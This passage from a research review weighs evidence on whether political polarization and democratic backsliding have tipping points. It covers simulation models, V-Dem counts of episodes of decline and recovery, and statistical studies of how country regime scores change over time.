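P is 0 if the two legislators belong to the same party and 1 if they don't. I is their disagreement on the issues, from 0 to 1, and β is the importance of party identity relative to the issues. The probability that a legislator moves closer to the other is 1/(1 + e^(10(D − 1 + α))), where D is the difference between them and α is intolerance. This probability falls below one half when D exceeds 1 − α, so a more intolerant legislator tends to move away at smaller differences.

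Applying the formula to two legislators from different parties, with α set at 0.3, shows where a lag in recovery could come from:

| Importance of party (β) | Chance of moving closer if they are 0.2 apart on the issues | Chance if they are 0.9 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 6% |

A typical pair starts about 0.2 apart. As party identity becomes more important, members of different parties go from nearly always attracting each other to usually repelling each other, and the parties separate on every issue. By then their views are so far apart that reducing the importance of party to zero raises the chance of moving closer only to 12 per cent.

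The full simulations show the same hysteresis as the two-state equation. With α at 0.1, polarization rises abruptly when party identity passes a critical value, and falls only when party identity drops to a second, much lower value. With α at 0.3, polarization never recedes, even if party identity stops mattering altogether. Intolerance must also drop below the level at which polarization rose before polarization falls, and the stronger party identity is, the further intolerance must drop. The results were similar with more than two parties.

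Macy and colleagues also introduced a shared threat, such as a pandemic or foreign attack, as an extra issue on which everyone initially agrees. A strong enough threat nearly always reunites the legislature, even when it is fully polarized, while a weak one almost never does. A threat of intermediate strength can pull the parties together, or their existing hostility can lead them to divide over it too. Two runs with identical settings (α and β both at 0.5 and a threat of intermediate strength) ended in opposite outcomes.

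This experiment applies the same shock to legislatures that are already polarized to different degrees, a comparison that national histories rarely allow. The chance that a legislature ends up polarized rises linearly with its level of polarization when the shock arrives. Resilience therefore declines smoothly, although each run ends in one of two very different states. The results fit one part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, that a shock reveals lost resilience, but not the other, that the odds suddenly worsen past some level of prior polarization.

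Macy and colleagues present a theoretical model and "make no claims about the model's predictive accuracy". They deliberately left out voters, lobbyists and party leaders who can punish dissent. They built on a model by Lu, Gao and Szymanski that had been fitted to the voting records of thirty US Congresses, but their own isn't based on any real legislature. They cite the partisan fight over masks during the Covid-19 pandemic as some support for the model, but they chose that example afterwards. They also warn against assuming that the same tipping points exist among voters or in feelings of hostility between parties, and pernicious polarization involves both.

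### Self-reinforcement in the US Congress

Leonard, Lipsitz and colleagues (2021), in *The nonlinear feedback dynamics of asymmetric political polarization*, compared a model with real votes. They wanted to explain why both parties in the US Congress have moved away from the centre, and why Republicans have moved further. Their main explanation is self-reinforcement. A party that becomes more extreme attracts donors, interest groups and leaders who punish moderates, and these push it further. In simplified notation, one party's position follows

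dx/dt = tanh(sx) − x + c

where x is the distance from the centre, s is the strength of self-reinforcement, and c is a slight built-in lean. The function tanh keeps the feedback between −1 and 1, and the term −x pulls the party back towards the centre. Near the centre the two forces balance at s = 1. If c is 0.01, a party with s at 0.9 settles about 0.10 from the centre, and one with s at 1.1 settles about 0.55 away.

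If s returns to 0.9, the party returns to 0.10, so changing self-reinforcement in this equation produces a threshold but no hysteresis. Leonard and colleagues expect reversal to be hard for another reason. In their simulations, parties with stronger self-reinforcement respond less to public opinion, so voters can help start polarization but then have little power to stop it. They leave open whether a large and lasting swing in opinion could still stop it.

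To apply the model, they raised or lowered each party's self-reinforcement, s, according to an annual survey measure of whether Americans want more liberal or more conservative policies. Conservative swings had been larger and longer, so they strengthened Republican self-reinforcement more. In the simulation, Republicans pass the critical value soon after taking the House of Representatives in the mid-1990s, while Democrats approach it but remain below.

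They then tested self-reinforcement against two alternatives, running 4,000 combinations of settings for each and comparing the results with scores based on congressional votes from 1979 to 2019. The alternatives were mutual opposition, where each party opposes whatever the other supports, and a model where parties follow public opinion without any feedback. The smallest average squared error was 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ for self-reinforcement, 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ for mutual opposition and 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ for no feedback. The best self-reinforcement run reproduced 80 per cent of the difference in how far the two parties had moved by 2019, compared with 57 per cent for mutual opposition and 45 per cent for no feedback.

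That is fairly good evidence for some kind of feedback, since the model fits much worse without it. It is weaker evidence that Republicans crossed a threshold, because nobody measured s and the date of the crossing depends on the starting value and sensitivity that the researchers chose. The first version of the simulation also wrongly moved Democrats sharply left in the early 1960s. The researchers improved the match by making Democrats less responsive to liberal opinion in those years. Revising a model this way can be justified, but its fit to the same period then counts for less.

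### Strong and weak social identities

Neither of these models covers ordinary citizens' dislike of the other party's supporters, which political scientists call affective polarization. It can grow even when people's policy views stay moderate. Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues proposed in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (2021) that communication technology increases affective polarization by making like-minded people easier to find. Online groups often form around something their members share, whereas people in neighbourhoods and workplaces have to get along with others who differ from them.

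Their simulation places 200 people in a ring and gives each one of four identities, all weak at first. Each person interacts with eight others, some neighbours and some chosen from anywhere in the ring because they share the person's identity. Meeting someone with the same identity strengthens it, and meeting someone with a different one weakens it. The size of each effect is the product of the two people's identity strengths.

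A rough calculation shows why a small change in contacts can reverse the effect. If the four identities are equally common and equally strong, one neighbour in four shares a person's identity, so the average neighbour contributes 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. With two chosen contacts and six neighbours, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and identities weaken. Replacing one neighbour with a third chosen contact raises the total to 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and identities strengthen. Törnberg and colleagues call the first regime fluid, with weak identities and mixed company, and the second solid, with strong identities and uniform company.

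They then raised the number of chosen contacts from zero to eight and lowered it again. Identities weakened only after the number fell far below the level at which they had strengthened, and the strongest identity remained dominant even when people met only their neighbours. Multiplying a person's identity strength by each neighbour's can explain this. Someone with an identity of strength 0.95 gains about 1.8 from two neighbours who share it at that strength, and loses about 0.3 to six neighbours whose different identities have a strength of only 0.05.

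However, the most persistent result in the simulation doesn't quite correspond to pernicious polarization, because it involves one strong identity surrounded by weak ones rather than two hostile camps. Two equally strong identities would tend to weaken each other in mixed neighbourhoods. The hysteresis also depends on how often people randomly swap places. It started to break up when Törnberg and colleagues reduced the probability of a swap from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

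### Can simple models identify a real tipping point?

The political scientist Scott de Marchi (2022) doubts that such models can identify the causes of polarization at all. In *The complexity of polarization*, he criticizes a different simulation, by Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest, in which people move towards those with similar opinions and away from those with distant ones. He objects that its results are close to its assumptions, so it is unsurprising that tolerance reduces polarization in the model. The model also predicts runaway polarization without explaining why a centrist population hadn't already polarized, which suggests that some moderating force is missing. It treats policy disagreement and emotional hostility as if they worked alike, and assumes that encounters between people with distant opinions always repel them, although research finds that some such encounters go well. The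 model is also difficult to refute, because the right settings can produce almost any outcome.

These criticisms apply unevenly to the three models above. Macy and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the first criticism, because a gap between the point where polarization rises and the point where it reverses is less obvious than a link between tolerance and harmony. But their simulated legislators would converge without repulsion, so the gap might disappear if real legislators seldom move away from a position because an opponent holds it. Törnberg and colleagues do model emotional attachment to a group, though they too assume that contact between different groups weakens identities when people interact as individuals. Nobody has measured the quantities on which their lag depends. The criticism that nothing could refute a model applies least to Leonard and colleagues, who compared rival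 mechanisms with voting records and rejected two.

De Marchi's objections mean that a simulation can show that a tipping point in polarization is possible under certain rules, but that evidence for those rules, and for where any real country stands, must come from elsewhere. The objections don't show that polarization lacks a tipping point.

### What happened to severely polarized democracies

History provides a partial check. V-Dem asks experts to rate political polarization in each country from 0 to 4, where 3 means supporters of opposing camps are more likely to have hostile than friendly interactions. *What Happens When Democracies Become Perniciously Polarized?* (McCoy and Press, 2022) counts 52 episodes since 1950 in which a democracy scored 3 or more for at least two years.

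In 26 of the episodes, the country later fell to a lower category in V-Dem's classification of political systems. Three went from liberal democracy to the less protective category of electoral democracy, and 23 became autocracies. In another 16 episodes, polarization fell below 3 while the country kept its democratic category, and in nine of those it stayed below 3 through 2020, when the data end. The remaining ten countries were still severely polarized and in the same category.

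Half is a high proportion, but it doesn't measure the effect of polarization. McCoy and Press give no matching figure for less polarized democracies and explicitly decline to infer that polarization caused the decline. Many of the countries were also poor or newly democratic, which could have endangered them anyway. In Chile between 1970 and 1973, for instance, polarization came before a closed autocracy, but we can't tell from the count alone how much polarization contributed.

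In the 26 episodes that ended in a downgrade, the median time from reaching a score of 3 to the downgrade was four and a half years. The time ranged from two years (Argentina, on two occasions) to 51 (Mauritius), and Hungary took eight. Democracies therefore do not promptly fail at a score of 3, although each country could still have its own causal threshold.

Severe polarization also does not always end in a downgrade. Bosnia and Herzegovina had been severely polarized since 1999 and Ecuador since 2007. McCoy and Press suggest that Bosnia's power-sharing arrangements between ethnic and religious groups, backed by international institutions, may have helped. Several of the ten, including the United States, had nevertheless declined on the more sensitive Liberal Democracy Index. The data end before the rapid American decline that Nord and colleagues report for 2025.

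Countries have recovered from polarization in different ways. Colombia depolarized after its Constitutional Court stopped a president from seeking a third term, and Bolivia did so after negotiations led to a constitutional referendum, but both later polarized again. In Timor-Leste, foreign troops helped stabilize the country and the prime minister resigned. The figure of nine lasting recoveries is uncertain because four of the countries, Guyana, Indonesia, Mauritius and Nepal, only dropped below 3 in 2020, the last year covered. Only Cyprus, El Salvador, Senegal, Suriname and Timor-Leste have any track record of sustained recovery.

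The count also understates recovery because each episode ends when a democracy is downgraded, so later improvement doesn't appear. Uruguay, for example, became a closed autocracy in 1973, yet McCoy and colleagues name it as one of only two South American countries not at pernicious levels of polarization in their recent data.

McCoy and colleagues looked at a longer period, from 1900 to 2020, and included autocracies. They found 105 cases in which polarization dropped below 3 for at least five years, about half of all severe episodes. Almost three-quarters followed a major upheaval, such as foreign intervention, violent conflict, a struggle for independence or regime change. Just under half lasted a decade or more, but many of those countries later polarized again, and only 14 per cent of the cases led to long-term depolarization.

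These findings contradict a literal point of no return, since countries escape severe polarization about half the time. They are more compatible with hysteresis, since most escapes followed a major upheaval. But upheavals were common in the twentieth century, and nobody can say how much they helped without knowing how often they failed to reduce polarization. A change of regime is also hard to interpret, because it may reduce polarization or result from whatever reduced it. Even a lower polarization score can mislead, because, as McCoy and colleagues point out, an autocrat may achieve it by repressing hostility that remains unresolved.

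### Does polarization cause backsliding, or follow from it?

Comparisons of many countries over time should be better at separating cause from effect. McCoy and colleagues describe an analysis by Somer, McCoy and Luke in which rising polarization predicted falls in liberal democracy scores, with the worst declines during long periods of severe polarization. According to McCoy and Press, the correlation remained strong when the researchers compared polarization with democracy one to five years later. The lag makes it less likely that democratic decline came first. But a leader who plans to dismantle checks on their power may stir up hostility first, and polarization would then predict the decline even if the leader's intentions drove both.

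*Political Polarization, Incumbents' Personalist Ambitions, and Democratic Backsliding* (2026), a cross-national study, reports that higher polarization tends to lower the level of democracy, and that the damage is greater under incumbents who seek personal power. It explains this by polarized citizens' greater willingness to endorse personal rule. The effect is therefore stronger under some leaders than others, which is different from a jump at some level of polarization.

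Gessler and Wunsch (2026) conclude in *A new regime divide?* that democratic backsliding may itself polarize a country over democracy. They surveyed voters in Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party had been remodelling the political system since 2010. Opposition voters liked supporters of other opposition parties better than government supporters, despite ideological differences, and attitudes to liberal democracy were the main divide. Gessler and Wunsch don't dispute the usual explanation that polarization leads to backsliding, and they expect each process to feed the other. They also note that Orhan (2022), whose study linked affective polarization to backsliding across countries, acknowledged that the direction of influence remained open to interpretation.

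A survey of one country can't settle the direction of causation either, since Hungarians' opinions about democracy may partly follow from their choice of party. But the result complicates the idea that polarization always protects a leader. If hostility to the government unites opposition parties that previously refused to cooperate, it can help remove the leader who provoked it. A polarization score could therefore be high whether the defence of democracy is weakening or strengthening.

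Research on individuals gives further reason for caution. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, a review of American research, found "scant evidence" that polarization directly contributes to backsliding, although it may make government less effective. In *From Partisan Hearts to Cynical Minds* (2025), Vanagt notes that several recent studies failed to find a causal link between polarization and weaker democratic attitudes, and suggests that polarization is a symptom of other influences. These results concern citizens' attitudes, while McCoy and Somer's account also depends on what politicians do. Leaders could use polarization to justify attacks on courts even if disliking the other party didn't make the average citizen less democratic.

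Somer, McCoy and Luke's finding that periods of severe polarization do the most damage comes closest to showing a nonlinear effect. It suggests that the same increase in polarization may matter more where polarization is already high, but this can be true without any tipping point. Janssen and Turkenburg (2026), in *Breaking free from linear assumptions*, study possible nonlinearity between affective polarization and citizens' support for democracy, but a nonlinear pattern in individual attitudes wouldn't establish a threshold in a country's institutions.

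Somer and McCoy propose that polarization's effect on democracy "may evolve through discontinuous leaps", which statistics may only partly capture. They could be right, since yearly averages can blur a sudden change. But if the standard methods would miss the leaps, failing to find them isn't evidence for the theory.

### Simulated so far, not observed

The available evidence doesn't show a real country crossing a tipping point in polarization. The simulations show how one could arise, and the American voting data support self-reinforcement, but the data don't identify a threshold without relying on the model. Historically, severe polarization has often persisted. A tipping point would explain this, but so would long-lasting causes, such as the legacy of war and the institutions built around ethnic identity in Bosnia.

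Studies define polarization differently, which makes it harder to combine their evidence. McCoy and Somer (2024), in *Polarization and Autocratization*, argue that it is difficult to draw general conclusions about how polarization relates to autocratization because researchers don't agree on how to define or measure polarization. Macy and colleagues simulate legislators' opinions, Törnberg and colleagues simulate the strength of identities, and V-Dem's experts rate hostility between camps. Finding a threshold in one of these does not show that the others have one.

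Macy and colleagues argue that tracking the level of polarization over time cannot reveal whether it is reversible. A better test would also track a suspected cause as it rises and then falls. Electoral rules are one candidate, because McCoy and Press think a rigid two-party system encourages division. They recommend proportional representation, which New Zealand adopted in the 1990s. If a severely polarized two-party country made that change and hostility soon fell back to its earlier level, this would be evidence against hysteresis. If hostility stayed high after new parties had broken up the two camps in parliament, a tipping point would become more plausible, provided researchers could rule out other causes of the lasting hostility.

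## Counts of how democracies decline, break down and recover

Polarization is only one possible cause of democratic decline. Other researchers count declines whatever their cause, which gives more direct evidence on how often decline is gradual and how often countries recover. Their estimates of the share of declines that end in breakdown range from 27 to 82 per cent, mostly because of what each researcher chose to include.

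### From coups to small legal steps

Bermeo divides backsliding into six forms. Three have become rarer since the Cold War: military coups whose leaders promise no return to democracy, self-coups, and blatant fraud on election day. The other three have persisted or become more common: executive aggrandizement, coups whose leaders promise to hold elections soon ("promissory" coups), and strategic manipulation of elections, such as disqualifying opponents or changing the rules long before the vote.

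Fujimori's 1992 self-coup in Peru was one of five in democracies during the 1990s, along with those in Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti. Bermeo counts only one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. A later one began in Tunisia in July 2021, when President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, which he dissolved in March 2022. Nord and colleagues find only six one-year falls in the Liberal Democracy Index since 2000 that were larger than the American fall of 2025. One was Tunisia's in 2022, and the other five followed military coups. Neither Peru nor Tunisia fits the prediction that institutions keep their form after losing their function, since both presidents shut down a parliament that obstructed them.

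Other researchers describe the same trend. *Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust, 2018) reports that military coups and self-coups have declined since 1990, and *Reply to Fiscella* (Rau and Stokes, 2025) notes a distinct rise in gradual erosion over the past 25 years. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) finds that since 2000, a democracy's yearly risk of a military coup has been about 0.9 percentage points lower than before, while its risk of a takeover by its own leader has been about 0.6 points higher. Takeovers by leaders have therefore mostly replaced coups instead of adding to them. However, Nord and colleagues describe a resurgence of coups in the Sahel.

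Promissory coups rose from 35 per cent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 per cent afterwards. Bermeo followed twelve of them in democracies between 1990 and 2012, and only Lesotho later saw a substantial improvement in political and civil rights. Most of the other coups were followed by elections, but the plotters or their favoured candidates won half of the elections that Western observers rated acceptable. An abrupt seizure of power can thus also lead to a country that holds elections but is not very democratic.

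Bermeo thought it was harder to rally people against gradual decline than against a coup, because changes to district boundaries or voter registration seem too obscure to draw mass protests. But she thought gradual decline was easier to reverse, because it leaves some institutions working and these can correct the others. The opposition can win back power if elections are still competitive, and people can organize if civil society still has some room. Autocracies that replaced democracies had also become shorter-lived and less harsh, though she left open whether the change in the forms of backsliding explained this.

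Her two examples, current as of late 2015, turned out differently from each other. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa had announced that he would not run again, and his successor later reversed much of what he had done. In Venezuela, the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature, yet Nord and colleagues now place the country among the least democratic in Latin America. A competitive election gave the opposition an opening in both countries, but it was not enough to reverse the decline in Venezuela.

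### What counts as an episode

Most of the recent counts use the Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset, which researchers at the V-Dem Institute built to track changes in democracy as processes with a beginning and an end. An autocratization episode is a continuous stretch of years in which a country becomes substantially less democratic. The dataset uses the Electoral Democracy Index, which is the electoral component of the Liberal Democracy Index, so it leaves out the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

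In *Deterring Dictatorship*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2020) define an episode of decline as beginning when the index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and they count it only if the total fall reaches 0.10. The episode ends once the index rises by 0.03 in a year or by 0.10 over five years, or once five years pass without a further fall. They count democracy as having broken down if the country stops holding multiparty elections for its executive. They also count it as broken down if the country drops into V-Dem's category of electoral autocracy, where elections take place but aren't free and fair enough, and then either holds an election while in that category or stays in it for five years.

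A country that starts at 0.80 and loses 0.02 a year enters the dataset after five years, and the researchers then date the episode back to the first fall. The delay can be much longer. Croatia's episode started in 2012, but the country first appeared on V-Dem's list of declining countries in the 2026 report. A country that lost 0.009 every year for twenty years would lose 0.18 in total and never appear, because its loss would not reach 0.01 in any single year. The dataset could therefore miss the slowest kind of decline, which is close to what the AI papers describe. It could also miss the weakening of a court, unless that affected elections or civil freedoms.

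The term "episode" doesn't imply gradual decline, since a coup that lowers the index by 0.40 in one year also counts. *Democracy in Trouble* identifies 75 episodes between 1900 and 2022 that began in democracies and have a known outcome. Forty of them, more than half, lasted less than three years. Nine of these short episodes started with a coup, and eleven others involved suspending the legislature or the electoral calendar. Small steps may nonetheless be typical of recent decades.

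Democracy survived three of the 40 short episodes (8 per cent) and seven of the 35 longer ones (20 per cent). Bermeo would expect a difference in this direction, but with only ten survivors it could easily be due to chance.

### Why breakdown rates differ

Nord and Lindberg (2025) count 99 episodes of decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Of the 64 that started in 1994 or later, 49 have a known outcome, and democracy broke down in 40 of those 49 (82 per cent). The other 15 were still under way in countries that were still democracies. The breakdown rate for all 64 will be 63 per cent if democracy survives in all 15 of these countries, and 86 per cent if it survives in none.

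Leaving out unfinished episodes may overstate how often recent declines end in breakdown. A coup that abolishes elections counts as a breakdown immediately, but a democracy counts as having survived only once its decline has ended, which can take five years to establish.

In their 2026 report, Nord and colleagues give a lower figure. Of the 44 countries then in an episode, 28 were democracies when it began, and 15 of those (54 per cent) had broken down. The outcome for the other 13 was still undecided. Eight of them first appeared on the list in that report or the one before, so their declines may have far to go. The list also excludes survivors, because a country leaves it when its decline ends, as Mauritius did after its 2024 election. If the researchers dropped the 13 undecided countries, as Nord and Lindberg did with theirs, the rate would be 15 out of 15. The 54 per cent therefore can't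 be used to estimate how many of the current declines will end in breakdown.

These rates apply only to democracies that have already lost at least 0.10. If courts or voters stop a leader after a loss of 0.08, the case isn't counted, so the rates are a poor guide to a leader's chances at the outset. A democracy's starting score also matters, because the cut-off between democracy and autocracy is about 0.50. A democracy that starts at 0.55 is already below the cut-off when it qualifies as an episode, while one that starts at 0.85 is still at 0.75.

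### Avoiding decline and surviving it

Many democracies never enter an episode of decline, and Nord and Lindberg find that 54 per cent have had no backsliding since 1994. Boese and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of resilience, avoiding the onset of decline and avoiding breakdown once decline has begun. In their version of the data, which covers 1900 to 2019, democracy broke down in 65 of 96 episodes and survived in 19, and the other 12 were unfinished.

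They estimated the two stages together because democracies that start to decline are not a random sample and may have weaknesses that also make breakdown more likely. The first stage used 3,759 years of democracy across different countries to estimate the chance that a democracy is in an episode in a given year. The second used the 330 of those years that fell within episodes to estimate the chance that democracy breaks down.

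Stronger limits on the executive from courts and from legislatures were each associated with a lower chance of decline, which was about 10 per cent where these limits were weakest and close to zero where they were strongest. Once decline had started, of the two, only the courts still made a detectable difference to the risk of breakdown. Long experience of democracy and democratic neighbours also reduced that risk. Boese and colleagues suggest that legislatures may have lost their power to restrain the executive by then, leaving the courts as the last remaining check on it.

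This would fit the prediction about form and function, since a legislature can keep meeting after it has stopped protecting democracy. But a leader who is too weak to capture the courts may also be too weak to end democracy, which would fit the statistics too. In that case, the courts' independence would be a sign of the leader's weakness, not the reason democracy survived.

The small number of survivors is a further reason for caution. Boese and colleagues found 19 among 84 finished episodes, while *Democracy in Trouble*, using a later version of the same dataset, found ten among 75. V-Dem recalculates its scores for all years annually, so some countries' classifications change. Most finished episodes end in breakdown in both versions, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

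### The case that backsliding is rarely fatal

Brownlee and Miao reach nearly the opposite conclusion, describing backsliding as "a generally nonfatal ailment". They identified 30 cases of backsliding and 28 of democratic breakdown between 2000 and 2019, and only eight cases were on both lists. Democracy survived in the other 22 cases of backsliding, or 73 per cent of the 30.

Brownlee and Miao use the same Electoral Democracy Index and minimum fall of 0.10, so the disagreement isn't about how large a fall has to be. Lowering the minimum to 0.08 adds one breakdown and four survivals, which leaves the breakdown rate almost unchanged, at 26 per cent.

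Much of the gap arises because Brownlee and Miao ask whether a country had backslid before its democracy broke down, whereas V-Dem's episodes include the fall that comes with the breakdown. If a coup cuts a stable democracy's score from 0.75 to 0.35, V-Dem's researchers record an episode that ended in breakdown, while Brownlee and Miao record a breakdown without backsliding. They count 20 such breakdowns. If each involved a fall of at least 0.10 and counted as an episode, there would be 28 breakdowns in 50 cases, or 56 per cent.

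More than half of those 20 breakdowns were takeovers by leaders already in office. No large measured decline came first, which fits poorly with the idea that elected leaders usually wear democracy down over many years. Some of these countries may have started close to the line between democracy and autocracy, where even a small decline would push them across it.

The two groups also define breakdown differently. Brownlee and Miao date breakdowns using the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, a separate dataset, and count Hungary as a survivor. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, but Brownlee and Miao reply that only one major research team uses that label. They also treat every backsliding democracy that had not broken down by the end of 2019 as a survivor, even if its decline was continuing, whereas Nord and Lindberg set unfinished cases aside.

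| Count | Cases | Breakdowns | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord and Lindberg, known outcomes since 1994 | 49 | 40 | 82% |
| Nord and Lindberg, including unfinished episodes | 64 | 40 | 63% |
| Brownlee and Miao, adding breakdowns without earlier backsliding | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| Nord and colleagues, episodes under way in 2025 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| Brownlee and Miao, earlier backsliding only | 30 | 8 | 27% |

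Critics disputed the last two choices. *The Danger Is Real* (2022) objects that calling Hungary and the United States survivors was premature, and *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"* (2022) finds the line between backsliding and breakdown not sharp enough. In *A Quiet Consensus*, their reply to the critics, Brownlee and Miao also describe an objection that backsliding is causing hidden damage that builds up over time, but they maintain that none of these objections overturns their basic conclusions. The objection about hidden damage is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, and a count that ends in 2019 can't confirm or refute it.

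Brownlee and Miao's question is more useful to somebody watching a democracy decline, because the drop in score that a coup causes gives no advance warning of the coup. But they count undecided cases as survivors, which makes their answer too reassuring. Nord and Lindberg handle those cases better, although their 82 per cent includes sudden breakdowns that no earlier decline foreshadowed. Neither figure is the probability that a democracy now in gradual decline will break down.

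Brownlee and Miao's strongest finding is that wealthier democracies are more likely to last. Leaving out income from oil and similar resources, they estimate that an average democracy with $1,000 of income per person has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of lasting twenty years. At $20,000 the chance is 97 per cent. Boese and colleagues found that wealth makes decline less likely to begin but has little effect on how it ends. The two results are compatible, since a country that never starts to decline also avoids breakdown. But they suggest that wealth protects a democracy less once decline has begun.

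### Recovery after breakdown

Breakdown is often temporary. Nord and Lindberg report that 54 per cent of breakdowns since 1994 led to a U-turn, in which a country democratizes again soon after the decline. From 1900 to 2023, 46 per cent of all episodes of decline that began in democracies ended this way. Most of these countries regained roughly their earlier level of democracy, and the turnaround came, on average, within five years of the start of the decline. Mass mobilization, an opposition united with civil society and the judiciary, and pressure from abroad seem to have helped in many cases.

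These figures contradict any general rule that countries never regain democracy once they lose it. Recoveries look fast partly because a U-turn, by definition, requires democratization to resume within five years. A country that returned to democracy after two decades wouldn't count, so the figures also understate how many countries eventually recover. But some recoveries don't last. Nord and Lindberg named Zambia as a recent success, but a year later Nord and colleagues classed it as a borderline electoral autocracy and used it to illustrate how fragile U-turns can be.

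The overall rate doesn't test Bermeo's view that gradual decline is easier to reverse, since it combines gradual and sudden breakdowns. A military government that seizes power and holds a fair election two years later can produce a U-turn, and so can voters who remove a leader after ten years of aggrandizement. The rate also doesn't measure hysteresis, which depends on whether checks recover when the pressure on them eases. Researchers have to study individual countries to see whether that happened.

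### Similar democracies with different outcomes

*Democracy in Trouble* pairs each of five democracies that survived executive aggrandizement with one that didn't. The researchers removed the 40 short episodes and two others that didn't fit the definition. For each survivor, they then chose the breakdown whose starting year and starting score on the Electoral Democracy Index were closest to its own.

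| Democracy survived | Starting score | Democracy broke down | Starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1971–1975 | 0.66 | Sri Lanka, 1970–1983 | 0.66 |
| Bulgaria, 2001–2018 | 0.72 | India, 2000–2017 | 0.74 |
| Ecuador, 2007–2013 | 0.70 | Turkey, 2005–2013 | 0.68 |
| South Korea, 2008–2014 | 0.85 | Hungary, 2006–2018 | 0.85 |
| Slovenia, 2011–2021 | 0.87 | Hungary, 2006–2018 | 0.85 |

Leaders in both halves of the table used much the same methods. They put pressure on the media and civil society in every case, and weakened the courts in every case except South Korea. Only those in Ecuador and Turkey suspended the legislature. That so few did so supports the prediction that institutions keep their form, but the sample made this result likely because the researchers had excluded episodes that began with the legislature closed.

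Where democracy survived, the leader had usually misjudged the situation. Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in India, overestimated how popular she still was, and lost the next election. Correa gave up the chance of another term in Ecuador, probably expecting to return after a caretaker president, but his chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, turned against him. In South Korea, the legislature and the courts removed President Park Geun-hye over a corruption scandal. Where democracy broke down, leaders more often deflected blame for their failures, for example by stirring up hostility to minorities, and several had large parliamentary majorities.

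Mistakes are easy to see in the record of a leader who lost. The matching also controls only for the date and the starting score, so other differences between the countries, such as the size of the leader's majority, could explain both the mistakes and the outcomes. Still, the pairs make it hard to believe that the amount of damage alone decides whether a democracy falls. India came closest to breakdown among the five survivors, and one election defeat reversed its decline.

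Election defeats did less to end the decline in other countries. In Slovenia and in India after 2000, the leader or party that had begun the decline lost office and later returned. In Bulgaria, Prime Minister Boyko Borisov resigned twice during the episode, and voters returned him to power each time. The governments in between did not continue the attack on democratic checks, but they didn't reform enough to end the episode. When the same leaders or parties came back, they resumed the attack where they had stopped. This resembles hysteresis, because the checks failed to recover fully when the pressure eased. The failure wasn't permanent in Bulgaria and Slovenia, which both count as survivors, though the researchers are cautious about Slovenia because its episode ended so recently.

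### Does the risk of breakdown rise smoothly or jump?

None of these studies settles whether the risk of breakdown rises smoothly as a democracy's losses accumulate or jumps at some point. Most record one outcome per episode, so they can show how many declines ended in breakdown but not how the risk changed during a decline. Boese and colleagues allowed the risk to vary with the number of years since an episode began, but only as a control. Time is also a poor measure of damage, since one country may lose 0.10 in ten years and another 0.40.

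A direct test would follow each democracy over time and compare its accumulated loss each year with its chance of breaking down the next. It would have to include declines smaller than 0.10, which the episode data leave out. It would also have to account for an overlap in measurement, because the same index measures the decline and helps define the breakdown. A country close to the cut-off is therefore more likely to cross it, whether or not it is near a causal threshold.

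Researchers could get around this problem by comparing countries that reached the same level by different routes. Suppose one democracy has fallen from 0.80 to 0.55 and another has stayed near 0.55 for decades, so both are equally close to the cut-off. If the first is much more likely to break down after a similar shock, accumulated damage matters separately from a country's current level. To find a threshold, researchers would then have to show that this extra risk rises sharply beyond a certain loss. The data include so few survivors that there may not be enough cases to show this.

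## Statistical tests for jumps and thresholds in country trajectories

A count of episodes records how each decline ended but omits most of the path there. Researchers at the University of Potsdam and the University of South Carolina have studied the whole path by treating a country's yearly scores like the positions of a drifting particle. They find that scores often stay still for years and then change a lot at once. Crossing a threshold could cause such a jump, but so could a coup or an invasion. Other researchers have looked for warning signs of an approaching threshold or tried to predict failure directly.

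### Two dimensions instead of one score

Wiesner, Bien and Wilson (2024), in *The principal components of electoral regimes*, used principal component analysis to reduce 24 V-Dem variables to two numbers for each country and year from 1900 to 2021, which gave 12,296 data points. The method finds the combinations of variables that preserve most of the differences in the data. Similarly, a tailor with 24 measurements of each customer could describe most people by overall size and how stout they are for that size.

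The first number is close to an ordinary democracy score and has a correlation of 0.94 with the Electoral Democracy Index. The second measures how well a state runs elections relative to how free its citizens are to speak and organize. Cuba and Vietnam score high on the second because they hold orderly elections but allow few liberties. Together the two numbers capture about 80 per cent of the variation.

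The second number is relevant to the prediction that institutions keep their form after they lose their function. Some of the least democratic countries run elections with little violence or vote buying, so a well-administered election is poor evidence that voters can remove the government. A single score can also hide a change, as in the United Kingdom, where the Electoral Democracy Index barely moved between 2011 and 2021 although civil liberties declined.

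Wiesner and colleagues also report a threshold near the middle of the first dimension. Countries with better elections tend to have more civil liberties above it and fewer below it. This pattern comes from comparing countries, so it doesn't show that a country declines abruptly when it crosses the threshold.

### Many small steps and a few very large ones

Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, used these two dimensions to study how countries move. They call a country's change from one year to the next a step. Most steps are tiny, but above a size of about 0.1 the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large steps are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Wealth also has a heavy tail, since some people are thousands of times richer than average.

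In the tail, the frequency of steps of size x is proportional to x^(−μ). If μ is 2, steps larger than 1 are a tenth as common as steps larger than 0.1. Uhlig and colleagues estimate μ at between 1.6 and 2.4, depending on where they start the tail. The estimate never settles on one value as the starting point moves, which they attribute to the upper and lower limits on V-Dem's scores. They call values in this range near-critical because a distribution without an upper limit has no finite average when μ is 2 or below. The term doesn't refer to a critical threshold in politics, and the average step in V-Dem's scores must be finite because the scores are bounded.

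The exact value matters for the prediction that decline comes in small steps. The largest step in the first dimension was about 11.2. If the tail runs from 0.1 to 11.2, the formula implies the following:

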